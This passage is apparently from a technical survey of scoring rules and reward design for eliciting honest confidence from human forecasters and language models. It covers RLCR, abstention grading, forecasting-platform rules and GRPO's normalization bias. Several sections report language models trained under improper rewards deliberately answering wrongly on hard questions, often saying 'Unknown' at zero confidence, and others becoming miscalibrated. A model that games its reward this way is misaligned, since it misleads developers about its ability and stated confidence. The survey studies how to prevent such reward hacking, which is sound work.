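A weak version of the definition allows ties in all three conditions. A reward for correctness alone meets only the weak version, since every stated confidence earns the same amount. Tan and colleagues prove that interpretability follows from proper scoring, which makes it redundant as a separate condition.

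Their Theorem 1 turns the definition into a test. For smooth $f$ and $g$, a scheme is weakly non-hackable over the whole range of confidences exactly when two things hold. First, there is a function $h(c)$, never positive, such that

$$f'(c) = (c-1)\,h(c), \qquad g'(c) = c\,h(c)$$

Second, $f(c) \geq g(c)$ as $c$ approaches 0. If $h$ is always negative, the scheme is strictly non-hackable.

The first part makes it optimal to state confidence honestly. With these slopes, the expected reward changes with the stated confidence $c$ at the rate $(c-p)\,h(c)$. When $h$ is negative, this rate is positive for $c < p$ and negative for $c > p$, so the expected reward is highest at $c = p$. For RLCR, $h(c) = -2$.

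The second part ensures that a model cannot gain by making its answer less likely to be right, whatever confidence it states. This holds if a right answer earns at least as much reward as a wrong one at every stated confidence. Because $f$ rises and $g$ falls as the stated confidence increases, checking the lowest confidence is enough.

| Reward scheme | Right, $f(c)$ | Wrong, $g(c)$ | $f$ and $g$ near $c = 0$ | Non-hackable? |
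|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | $1$ | $0$ | 1 and 0 | Weakly |
| Brier alone | $-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | −1 and 0 | No |
| Log alone | $\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | −∞ and 0 | No |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 0 and 0 | Strictly |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | $1-2(1-c)^2$ | $-2c^2$ | −1 and 0 | No |
| Correctness + log | $1+\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | −∞ and 0 | No |
| Brier-log hybrid | $c$ | $c+\ln(1-c)$ | 0 and 0 | Strictly |

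RLCR only just meets the condition, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at a stated confidence of exactly 0. A model that always stated 0 would therefore have no incentive to improve its answers until it tried a higher confidence.

A scheme that fails the test encourages sabotage only on some questions. With correctness plus twice the Brier score, sabotage raises the expected reward only when the model's chance of being right is below 0.5. With correctness plus the log score, the threshold is about 0.648. The theory therefore predicts that sabotage will be concentrated on hard questions. Tan and colleagues warn that developers could miss this if accuracy on the other questions improved enough to raise the average.

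The log score is also safe if the principal gives it a small enough weight and excludes extreme confidences. Tan and colleagues tested a weight of $1/\ln 202$, about 0.19, with a minimum confidence of 1/202. Even at that confidence, a right answer earns 0 and a wrong one earns slightly less, so deliberately giving a wrong answer never increases the reward.

### Selective sabotage on real questions

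The main experiments used Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on four datasets. With the Brier or the log score alone, accuracy was below 0.1% on all four. The table shows accuracy under the other schemes on two of the datasets: a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, and DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult math problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA easy | HotpotQA medium | HotpotQA hard | DeepMath easy | DeepMath medium | DeepMath hard |
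|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 40.6% | 42.6% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 22.6% | 29.2% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

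The results on HotpotQA match the prediction. Doubling the Brier term reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The log version, which has a higher break-even point, reduced accuracy more at every difficulty level. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

"Unknown" is arguably a good answer when the necessary paragraph is missing. Tan and colleagues count it as wrong, though they acknowledge that it is unclear whether a model should then say that it lacks information or guess with low confidence. But the model trained for correctness alone got 21% of the hard questions right, so the others were answering "Unknown" to some questions that they could have learned to answer correctly.

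The collapse on DeepMath is more severe than the incentives alone would produce. Under a reward of correctness plus twice the Brier score, a model should still answer any question on which it is more than 50% sure. There must have been some questions like this, because the model trained for correctness got 53% of the easy problems right. Overconfidence early in training is a likely cause, because even answers worth giving lose reward on average until the model learns to lower its confidence. Once the model stops giving real answers, a policy gradient has none to reinforce.

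The two hackable schemes did little harm on the other two datasets. On the original HotpotQA, which keeps all the paragraphs, models trained with them scored within about one percentage point of those trained on plain correctness. This may partly explain why Damani and colleagues saw no exploitation. They trained on questions with missing paragraphs but reported HotpotQA accuracy on questions with both needed paragraphs present, where sabotage is rewarded least. They also used a larger model.

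Passing the test doesn't guarantee good training. The Brier-log hybrid gives no incentive for sabotage, but training with it led to far lower accuracy on DeepMath than training with RLCR. When an answer has a 40% chance of being correct, honestly reporting 40% confidence has an expected reward of 0.09 under the hybrid and 0.16 under RLCR. The hybrid's penalty for a confident mistake is also unbounded. Tan and colleagues also built a family of non-hackable schemes that punish overconfidence and underconfidence to different degrees, and most of these led to about the same accuracy as rewarding correctness alone.

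### Several answers, each with a confidence

A single answer with a single confidence leaves out what the model thinks of the alternatives. A doctor who is 40% sure of tuberculosis would also want to know whether pneumonia is the next most likely diagnosis. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR to a list of $K$ different answers, each with its own confidence $c_i$. If $y_i$ is 1 when answer $i$ is right and 0 otherwise, the reward is

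$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Each right answer earns a full point, but each Brier penalty has a weight of only $1/K$. With three answers ($K = 3$), a right answer stated with a confidence of 0 still earns 2/3 of a point more than a wrong answer stated with the same confidence, so deliberately answering wrong clearly lowers the reward. The smaller weight also weakens the incentive to state accurate confidences relative to the incentive to answer correctly.

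Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks to give three answers at a time. They compared it with a single-answer RLCR model that they sampled three times.

- In medical diagnosis, where several conditions can count as correct, each list contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, against 0.65 from three separate samples, and used 510 tokens of text instead of 1,378. But the first answer on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.
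- In programming, each list contained 1.38 correct programs instead of 0.89, and the first program was right 48% of the time instead of 27%.
- On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, which have one correct answer each, the average rose from 0.22 to 0.27.

Calibration varied much more. On diagnosis, the model accurately estimated the chance that its list contained at least one right answer, with a calibration error of 0.02, compared with 0.13 for a multi-answer model trained without the Brier term. On programming, the Brier term reduced this error from 0.44 to 0.26, which is still large.

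On HotpotQA, the calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, much worse than the single-answer model's 0.13. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to state confidences that added up to 1, as though the right answer had to be on the list, but the list contained it less than 30% of the time. Their format rule allowed a lower total, and the Brier term rewarded lowering it, but the model did not produce lower totals often enough during training to learn to report them.

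## Abstaining and choosing which questions to answer

A strictly proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy on any question the agent answers, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to answer. Suppose a forecaster believes that one event has a probability of 0.5 and another a probability of 0.95. If she reports both beliefs honestly, she expects Brier losses of 0.25 and 0.0475, an average of about 0.149. If she skips the first question, her expected average falls to 0.0475. She is honest in both cases, but skipping withholds a forecast that the principal wanted.

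An honest agent with belief $q$ expects a score of $G(q)$, so it gains by answering only if $G(q)$ is higher than the score for skipping. Suppose the principal adds up Brier scores and gives 0 for a skipped question. The agent then does best by never answering, because no Brier score is above 0. If the principal adds 1 to the score for each answer, every answer has a positive expected score and the agent does best by answering everything. Adding a constant doesn't change which report is best, but when the agent can skip questions, the constant determines which ones it answers.

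### Averages, totals and the crowd

Forecasting platforms are websites where people, mostly unpaid, forecast political and technological events and compete on leaderboards. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) analyzed the scoring on the platforms Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus. The rules described here are those of 2021.

When a platform ranks people by their average Brier score, a forecaster who skips a question keeps her current average. If her average loss is 0.04, she should skip every question on which her belief is between about 0.042 and 0.958, even if she knows the exact probability. A forecast between 0.2 and 0.8 is certain to worsen her average, because even the favorable outcome gives a loss above $0.2^2 = 0.04$. She should skip more questions as her average improves.

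Platforms can adjust for a question's difficulty by subtracting the crowd's score from the forecaster's. But if they average these relative scores, she still has a reason to skip questions on which the crowd is nearly right. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and she knows that it won't happen. Reporting 0 beats the crowd's Brier loss by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so this correct forecast would lower her ranking.

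Adding up the relative scores solves this problem. If the crowd's forecast is $c$ and her belief is $q$, she expects to beat the crowd by $(q-c)^2$, which is never negative. However, the relative score that Sempere and Lawsen analyze subtracts the average of the other forecasters' scores, not the score of their average forecast. If two others forecast 0.2 and 0.8, their average loss is 0.34 whatever happens. Someone who knows nothing about the question can report the crowd's average, 0.5, and have a loss of only 0.25, which is a certain gain of 0.09 over the others. Copying the crowd is therefore better than skipping the question. It also makes the crowd's forecast slower to respond to news, because people who copy it rarely update. Subtracting the score of the average forecast would reduce the gain from copying to zero.

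A platform can also fill in the crowd's forecast for every question a person skips, then average the person's scores over all questions. This produces the same ranking as summing each person's scores relative to the crowd forecast, because a skipped question adds zero to that sum. The table compares these rules with two kinds of coverage requirement.

| Rule | Selection it stops | Selection it leaves |
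|---|---|---|
| Average score | None | Skipping uncertain questions |
| Average score relative to the crowd | Skipping questions because they are hard for everyone | Skipping questions on which the crowd is nearly right |
| Sum of scores relative to the crowd's forecast, or the crowd's forecast filled in | Skipping questions on which the forecaster disagrees with the crowd | Putting effort only into questions with large disagreements |
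| Minimum number of answers | Building a record on a handful of easy questions | Choosing the easiest questions that meet the minimum |
| Compulsory answers to every question | All skipping within the set | Choosing which tournaments to enter, and answering carelessly |

Good Judgment Open required candidates for "Superforecaster" to be in the top 2% and to have made more than 100 forecasts, but let them choose which questions to answer.

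### Choosing when to answer

A forecaster who answers every question may still delay answering. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, studies prediction markets in which each participant replaces the market's current forecast and earns the resulting improvement in score. A proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal for a participant who considers only the present forecast, but one who expects to forecast again also has to consider what the others will learn from that forecast.

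In one of his examples, an expert and the public predict a number $x$. Each signal they receive is either too high or too low by the same unknown amount, with equal probability, so anyone who sees a high signal and a low one can average them to find $x$. The expert gets a signal on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. If she reveals her first signal, there is a 50% chance that the public will work out $x$ on Monday and leave her nothing to add. If she stays silent until Tuesday, she has a 75% chance of being able to announce $x$ then. Under the log score, an exact answer is worth so much more than an approximate one that she should stay silent.

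Ban proposes paying less for later forecasts. With a steep enough discount, reporting honestly and promptly is optimal in almost all of the settings he considers. The discount fails when the outcome and one person's signal together determine the other's signal exactly. He also considers paying everyone the score of the final forecast, which removes the reason to hide information but gives nobody a reason to hurry and pays people who contribute nothing.

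### When the outcome decides which forecasts count

The principal can also create a selection problem by choosing which forecasts to score after seeing what happened. Suppose floods occur on 5% of days and a newspaper reviews only the forecasts for those days. An honest forecaster who said 5% every day has a Brier loss of 0.9025 on the flood days, while one who said 100% every day has a loss of 0. Averaged over all days, the honest forecaster's loss is 0.0475 and the other's is 0.95. Lerch and colleagues named this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

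A milder version arises whenever the weight of a forecast depends on the outcome. Let the principal multiply a strictly proper score by $w_1$ if the event happens and by $w_0$ if it doesn't. The agent's best report is then

$$p = \frac{w_1 q}{w_1 q + w_0(1-q)}$$

The best report equals $q$ only if the two weights are the same or the agent is certain. If the principal ignores cases in which the event didn't happen, $w_0$ is 0 and the best report is 1 for any belief above 0.

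Sempere and Lawsen found such weights in Good Judgment Open's coverage rule. The platform multiplied a forecaster's average score on a question by the share of the time the question was open during which she had a forecast in place. A question closed when its answer became known. Suppose a one-year question asks about an event that has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark and otherwise won't happen. If the event happens, the forecast for the first two weeks covers the whole time the question was open and counts in full. If it doesn't, the same forecast counts for only 2/52. The forecaster's best report for those two weeks is therefore 74%, although she believes the chance is 10%.

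The platform could fix this by dividing by the question's planned length instead of its actual length, as Metaculus already did. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had known of the flaw and raised it during a forecasting program run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but that the other participants voted against correcting it.

Impatient forecasters can recreate these weights even under a correct rule. One of CSET-Foretell's top forecasters commented on a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. The question could resolve "yes" soon and earn him points, but it would probably take years to resolve "no", by which time he wouldn't care about his score, so his $w_0$ was close to zero.

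A principal who cares mainly about disasters can build that emphasis into the scoring rule. For a river's peak level, the principal can use the continuous ranked probability score, which combines Brier scores across thresholds, and give more weight to the thresholds above flood level. These weights don't depend on the outcome, so the weighted score is still proper. Every day is still scored, so a forecaster who always predicts a flood loses points on dry days. Dropping the low thresholds entirely removes the incentive to be honest about low water levels, but keeping a small weight on them preserves it.

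### Why grading encourages language models to guess

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models state falsehoods confidently. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

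Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest. A second model gives the same 70 answers, guesses on the other 30 and gets 3 of them right. The second model scores higher, 73 to 70, despite making 27 false statements. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guidelines "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer containing invented facts. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

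Their proposal is to set a confidence threshold $t$ and state it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, answering has an expected score of

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when $q > t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the preprint lists 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points. At 60%, the expected score is $-0.6$, so the model should abstain.

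Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the prompt because, when the penalty for errors is unstated, no single model can score best under every possible penalty unless it is always right. A heavier penalty favors models that abstain more often. If the prompt gives the threshold, one model can adjust how often it abstains to suit each penalty, and testers can check whether it does by comparing its accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

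### From one threshold to a stated confidence

A quiz with a single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. With $t = 0.75$, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer. To learn the exact confidence, the principal could give the model the same question under every threshold from 0 to 1. A model with confidence $c$ would answer at every threshold below $c$ and abstain at the others.

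The model doesn't have to take all these quizzes. It can state $c$ once, and the principal can work out what it would have earned. If $w(t)$ is the weight on the quiz with threshold $t$, the total rewards for a right and a wrong answer are

$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

With the weight $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, these become

$$f(c) = 2c - c^2 = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad g(c) = -c^2$$

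This is the correctness-plus-Brier reward used in RLCR. A model that states a confidence of 0.7 gets 0.91 if it is right and −0.49 if it is wrong. In each case, the reward equals the model's weighted average over all the quizzes.

The result also explains why RLCR rewards both honesty and effort. In each quiz, a model does best by comparing its true chance of being right with the threshold, and raising that chance never lowers its expected score. Both properties carry over to the average. Tan and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that any continuous, non-negative weight gives a weakly non-hackable reward, provided the integral for right answers is finite. They add that the reward is strictly non-hackable if the weight is positive at every threshold, which follows from their Theorem 1. Equal weights, $w(t) = 1$, give $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, which is the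 Brier-log hybrid. Its penalty for confident mistakes is unbounded because quizzes with thresholds near 1 have very large penalties. The weight $2(1-t)$ shrinks those penalties enough to keep the total finite.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also train directly on the quizzes, with a different threshold in each prompt. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, did this with GRPO, but the model made about the same number of false statements at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in GRPO. The standard version takes the reward for each answer in a sampled group, subtracts the group's average, then divides by the group's standard deviation.

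Suppose a group contains four wrong answers and four abstentions. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the average is −1.5, so wrong answers are 1.5 below it and abstentions 1.5 above. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is also 1.5, gives −1 and +1. The result is the same if a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the size of the penalty, which is what distinguishes one threshold from another, does not affect it. The size can matter only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

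He and colleagues removed the division, but prompts with high thresholds then had such large penalties that they could dominate training. They therefore multiplied all the rewards at threshold $t$ by $(1-t)^b$ and gradually raised $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. This factor is positive, so it leaves the best decision unchanged. At $b = 1$, a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one $-t$. When they fixed $b$ at 0, the model's abstention rate fluctuated sharply, and when they fixed it at 1, the model did not learn to distinguish the thresholds.

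Two Qwen3 models were trained on 15,000 math problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, some with missing paragraphs, and tested on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. At 0.9, its average accuracy was still below the target. When told to answer everything, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only for correctness. These figures come from one training run per method.

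High accuracy on answered questions can hide excessive abstention, because a model can achieve it by answering only the questions that are easy for it. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, raising the threshold removed wrong answers much faster than right ones. At low thresholds, the share of right answers hardly fell, so the model was mostly abstaining where it would have been wrong.

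The comparison with RLCR contains a clearer case of over-abstention. He and colleagues trained the smaller model with RLCR and replaced its answer with an abstention whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, the model was right 93% of the time, but its average shortfall from the ten target accuracies, which ran from 0 to 0.9, was 0.09. Their formula counts answering nothing as zero accuracy, so it gives this figure when a model meets the first nine targets and answers nothing at 0.9. The model apparently never stated a confidence of 0.9 or more, so a user who asked for 90% accuracy would have received no answers, even though the model could have met that target by answering every question.

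On obscure facts, the models had the opposite problem. He and colleagues also computed a score that gives $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, averaged over the ten thresholds. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, the larger model trained with their method scored −0.132. The model trained only for correctness did worse, at −0.309, but a model that always abstained would have scored 0. The penalties made the correct decision optimal, but the model could make that decision only if it could tell which facts it didn't know.

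## How clipping, thresholds and normalization change the best report

Principals often alter a score before using it as a reward. They may cap it to keep it finite, convert it to pass or fail, or rescale it so that hard and easy questions count equally. A proof that the original score is proper doesn't apply to the altered version.

A test in Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, helps to identify the safe alterations. At the best report, a slightly higher one would gain as much in expectation if it rains as it would lose if it doesn't. If the score is smooth, honesty can therefore be best for every belief only if

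$$-\frac{S'(p, 0)}{S'(p, 1)} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $S'$ is the slope of the score as the report changes. For the Brier score at a report of 0.8, the slope is 0.4 if it rains and −1.6 if it doesn't. The ratio is 4, which matches the odds of 4 to 1 that a report of 0.8 expresses.

Multiplying the score by a positive constant preserves the ratio of the two slopes, so the best report stays the same. A nonlinear transformation usually changes the ratio, and with it the best report. Taking the square root of the Brier loss gives the linear score's penalty, so an agent with a belief of 0.8 would report 1. If the principal squares the Brier loss instead, to punish large errors more, the same agent's best report is about 0.61.

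### A floor under the log score

Suppose a designer keeps the log score finite by setting a floor of $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.30$, and a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.85. The table shows her expected score for four reports.

| Report | Log score | Log score with a floor of ln 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (honest) | **−0.42** | −0.42 |
| 0.90 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| 0.95 | −0.49 | −0.39 |
| 1.00 | −∞ | **−0.35** |

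With the floor, claiming certainty earns the full 0 points on rainy days and scores no worse on dry days than a report of 0.9. Certainty is the best report for any belief above about 0.76. But the honest report of 0.85 still scores better on average than 0.9, so a learner that only tries reports close to 0.85 might not discover that certainty is better.

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a floor of $\ln 0.001$ on the logarithmic score rewards false certainty when the less likely outcome has a probability $\delta$ below 0.001. If that outcome occurs, an honest forecaster and one who claimed certainty in the other outcome both get the floor. If it doesn't, the honest forecaster gets $\ln(1-\delta)$ and the other gets 0. Claiming certainty therefore raises the expected score by $-(1-\delta)\ln(1-\delta)$, which is positive. The same argument works for any floor.

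With two outcomes, a floor this low hardly matters. Exaggeration raises the expected score only when the less likely outcome has a probability below about 0.0027, and then by at most about 0.001 points per forecast. But if the principal asks about rare disasters, the difference between a 1 in 500 chance and no chance may be the information it wants.

The same floor can distort reports much more when there are many possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives one candidate a 50% chance of winning a prize and each of 500 others a 0.1% chance. Her honest reports for the 500 are already at the floor, so she loses nothing by reporting zero for all of them. Moving their combined 50% to the favorite raises her expected score by about 0.35.

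A principal can avoid the problem by limiting the reports instead of the score. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) accepted only probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. This keeps the log score finite, and an agent whose belief is within that range still does best by reporting it. An agent that is 99.9% sure does best by reporting 0.99. The limit works because it removes both the extra reward and the extra penalty for claiming certainty. The Brier score is already bounded, so it needs no floor.

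Replacing all negative rewards with zero is more harmful. Under RLCR, the correctness-plus-Brier reward, only wrong answers earn negative rewards. With this change, a wrong answer earns zero at any stated confidence, so the model does best by always stating a confidence of 1.

### Pass marks

Suppose a forecast passes if its Brier loss is at most 0.04, which means it must be within 0.2 of the outcome. A forecaster who believes 0.6 never passes by reporting honestly, because her loss is either 0.16 or 0.36. If she reports 0.8 or more, she passes whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time by her own estimate. Everyone with a belief between 0.2 and 0.8 has a similar reason to exaggerate. A forecaster who believes 0.95 passes honestly whenever the event happens, but any other report from 0.8 to 1 would pass just as often.

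A lenient pass mark instead rewards vague reports. If the highest permitted loss is 0.25 or more, a report of 0.5 always passes, so a forecaster can pass without knowing anything about the event.

Applying a pass mark to average loss can still reward misreporting. Suppose a forecaster makes ten independent forecasts and passes if her average loss is at most 0.21. If she believes 0.6 each time and reports it honestly, she passes only when at least eight of the ten events happen, a 17% chance. If she reports 0.7 each time, seven are enough, and her chance rises to 38%. A forecaster who believes 0.9 each time also gains by reporting 0.7, which raises her chance from 93% to 99%. If each forecaster must give the same report for all ten events, 0.7 is the best choice for both, so a reader can't tell from their reports which of them is more confident.

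A principal who must give a pass or a fail can restore the incentive for honesty by using a lottery. If a forecast passes with probability 1 minus its Brier loss, honest reporting maximizes the chance of passing, because that chance is linear in the score. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.6 then passes 76% of the time by reporting 0.6 and 72% of the time by reporting 0.8.

### Skill scores

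Skill scores are meant to adjust for how easy the weather is to predict, which is why a forecaster in a desert can earn a high score. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's loss divided by the loss of a reference forecast, usually the long-run frequency of the event. It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts with the same loss as the reference.

Dividing a forecaster's loss by a number fixed in advance is harmless. But a skill score divides by the loss of a reference forecast, which often depends on the outcome. Murphy (1973), in *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts*, showed that two common versions of the skill score, one for individual forecasts and one for collections of them, are improper.

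Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the principal divides each forecast's loss by the loss from forecasting 0.3. The divisor is 0.49 on a rainy day and 0.09 on a dry one, so errors on dry days count more than five times as much. A forecaster who believes 0.5 does best by reporting

$$\frac{0.5/0.49}{0.5/0.49 + 0.5/0.09} \approx 0.155$$

This is the earlier formula for scores weighted by outcome, with weights of 1/0.49 and 1/0.09. If the principal adds up the losses on all days before dividing, one day's weather has much less effect on the divisor. If the forecaster expects rain on 30% of the other days, her best report is about 0.45 with ten forecasts and 0.495 with a hundred. Murphy similarly found that the version for collections of forecasts encourages only modest misreporting and is approximately strictly proper with 100 or more.

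According to Jolliffe and Stephenson, the Brier skill score is also improper in finite samples if the principal estimates the long-run frequency from the same days it scores. A suitably designed skill score can be proper. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests language-model agents by replaying past news in order, includes a proof that its Brier skill score is strictly proper for a fixed question, for example. The log score is a poor basis for a skill score when the forecast is a probability density for a continuous quantity, because the perfect forecast then has no finite expected score to serve as the end of the scale (*Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, 2026).

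Some meteorologists also wanted scores to be equitable, meaning that all constant forecasts have the same expected score. The Brier score is not equitable. Where it rains on 30% of days, always forecasting 0.3 scores −0.21 on average and always forecasting 0.5 scores −0.25. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no score that averages over separate forecasts can be both proper and equitable. Where the frequency of rain is $\pi$, equitability requires the ratio of slopes to be $\pi/(1-\pi)$ at every report, but properness requires it to be $p/(1-p)$, which changes with the report.

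Therefore, claims that equitable scores discourage hedging (reporting something other than what the forecaster believes) don't apply to probability forecasts. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) traces these claims to forecasts that only name a category. For those forecasts, hedging has come to mean relabeling them after the fact to improve the average score.

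Unequal weights don't change the best report if the principal fixes them in advance. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, consider an agent that at every step states its chance of completing a task. They prove that a weighted sum of strictly proper scores elicits the honest probability at each step if the weights are positive and don't depend on the run.

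For completed runs, the default formula sets the first step's weight to $2/(T+1)$, where $T$ is the run's actual length. Suppose successful runs take four steps and failed ones take nine. The first forecast then has a weight of 0.4 if the agent succeeds and 0.2 if it fails, so an agent that believes it has a 50% chance of success does best by reporting 67%. Basing the weights on the maximum permitted length would avoid this.

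### How GRPO turns scores into updates

GRPO contains the same kind of division, which made larger penalties ineffective in training models to abstain and can also distort forecasts. If the $G$ outputs sampled for a prompt have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, training makes output $i$ more or less likely depending on the sign and size of its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

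The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Subtracting the group's mean reward is harmless when each reward depends only on the output that earned it. (Rewards that also depend on the other samples create contests, which are a separate problem.) For a given outcome, the subtraction lowers every report's reward by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the reports compare. Ye and colleagues prove that it multiplies the expected update by $1 - 1/G$, where $G$ is the number of samples in the group, without changing the update's direction. With 16 samples, the expected update is 15/16 as large.

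Dividing by the standard deviation can change which report training favors. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model's four sampled reports are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Under the Brier score, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't. The table shows each report's advantage, with and without the division.

| Report | Happens | Doesn't happen | Expected | Happens (divided) | Doesn't happen (divided) | Expected (divided) |
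|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | 0.215 | 0.005 | −1.50 | 1.28 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | −0.015 | 0.085 | **0.015** | −0.26 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.035 | −0.065 | 0.005 | 0.62 | −0.39 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | 1.14 | −1.40 | **0.38** |

The accurate report of 0.7 has the highest expected advantage without the division, but 0.9 has the highest with it. A report of 0.9 brings a large loss if the event doesn't happen, but the division multiplies that loss by only about 6, and it multiplies the gain if the event does happen by about 18.

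The division doesn't cause this bias on a math problem with a fixed answer and a reward for correctness alone. It rescales all the rewards in a group by the same factor, which can change how much each problem influences training but not which answer is best. The bias arises in forecasting because the same prompt can have different outcomes, each with its own divisor.

### The tilted target

Ye and colleagues derive the report that the divided rewards favor. Let outcome $k$ have a true probability $q(k)$, given the evidence that the model has found, and let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of the rewards if that outcome occurs. For large groups, the update pushes the reports toward

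$$\tilde q(k) = \frac{q(k)/(\sigma_k + \epsilon)}{\sum_j q(j)/(\sigma_j + \epsilon)}$$

If an event has an 80% chance of happening and the standard deviation is twice as large when it doesn't happen, the target is $0.8/(0.8 + 0.2/2) \approx 0.89$. The target equals the true probability only if the standard deviation is the same for every outcome.

The target also moves as the model learns. Bereket and Leskovec, who first identified the bias for yes-or-no events, simulated this for an event with a 70% chance. The bias was negligible while the model's reports were spread evenly over the whole range. Once the reports gathered around 0.7, the division favored higher ones, and the bias grew as the reports rose.

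When all the reports are close to some value $p$, the standard deviation of their scores for each outcome is proportional to the slope of the score there. Any smooth strictly proper score is $p/(1-p)$ times as steep at $p$ when the event doesn't happen as when it does. This ratio makes honesty optimal, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. A small increase in the report then gains as much when the event happens as it loses when it doesn't, just as under the linear score. The model therefore keeps raising its reports for events with a probability above 1/2 and lowering them for events with a probability below 1/2. The bias fades only if the reports become so similar that the standard deviation of their scores is no larger than $\epsilon$.

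With more than two outcomes, the distortion can take other forms. Ye and colleagues show that it makes the target distribution more confident if more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations. Otherwise, it can flatten the distribution or move probability from one outcome to another.

### Overconfidence in trained models

Bereket and Leskovec tested this first on 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each category with its own hidden frequency of "yes". They trained a minimal model to report a probability for each category, with the log score as its reward. Standard GRPO drove the reports to 0.99 for categories with a frequency above 0.5 and to 0.01 for those below it, as the slope argument predicts. The calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they removed the division.

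They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-perturbation experiments. Given a gene's name and a list of 15 marker genes, the model output the probability that suppressing the gene would strongly affect the cell characteristics associated with the markers. On genes not seen in training, the calibration error was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 without the division. RLOO and PPO, two other policy-gradient methods that don't divide, had errors of 0.040 and 0.038.

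Accuracy was 67% with the division and 68% without it, counting a forecast as right if it was on the correct side of 0.5. A developer who tracked only accuracy would probably have missed the problem. The calibration comparison may overstate the harm to a carefully monitored model, because the GRPO model's reward on validation data started to fall early in training, and Bereket and Leskovec kept training it to see where its predictions would end up.

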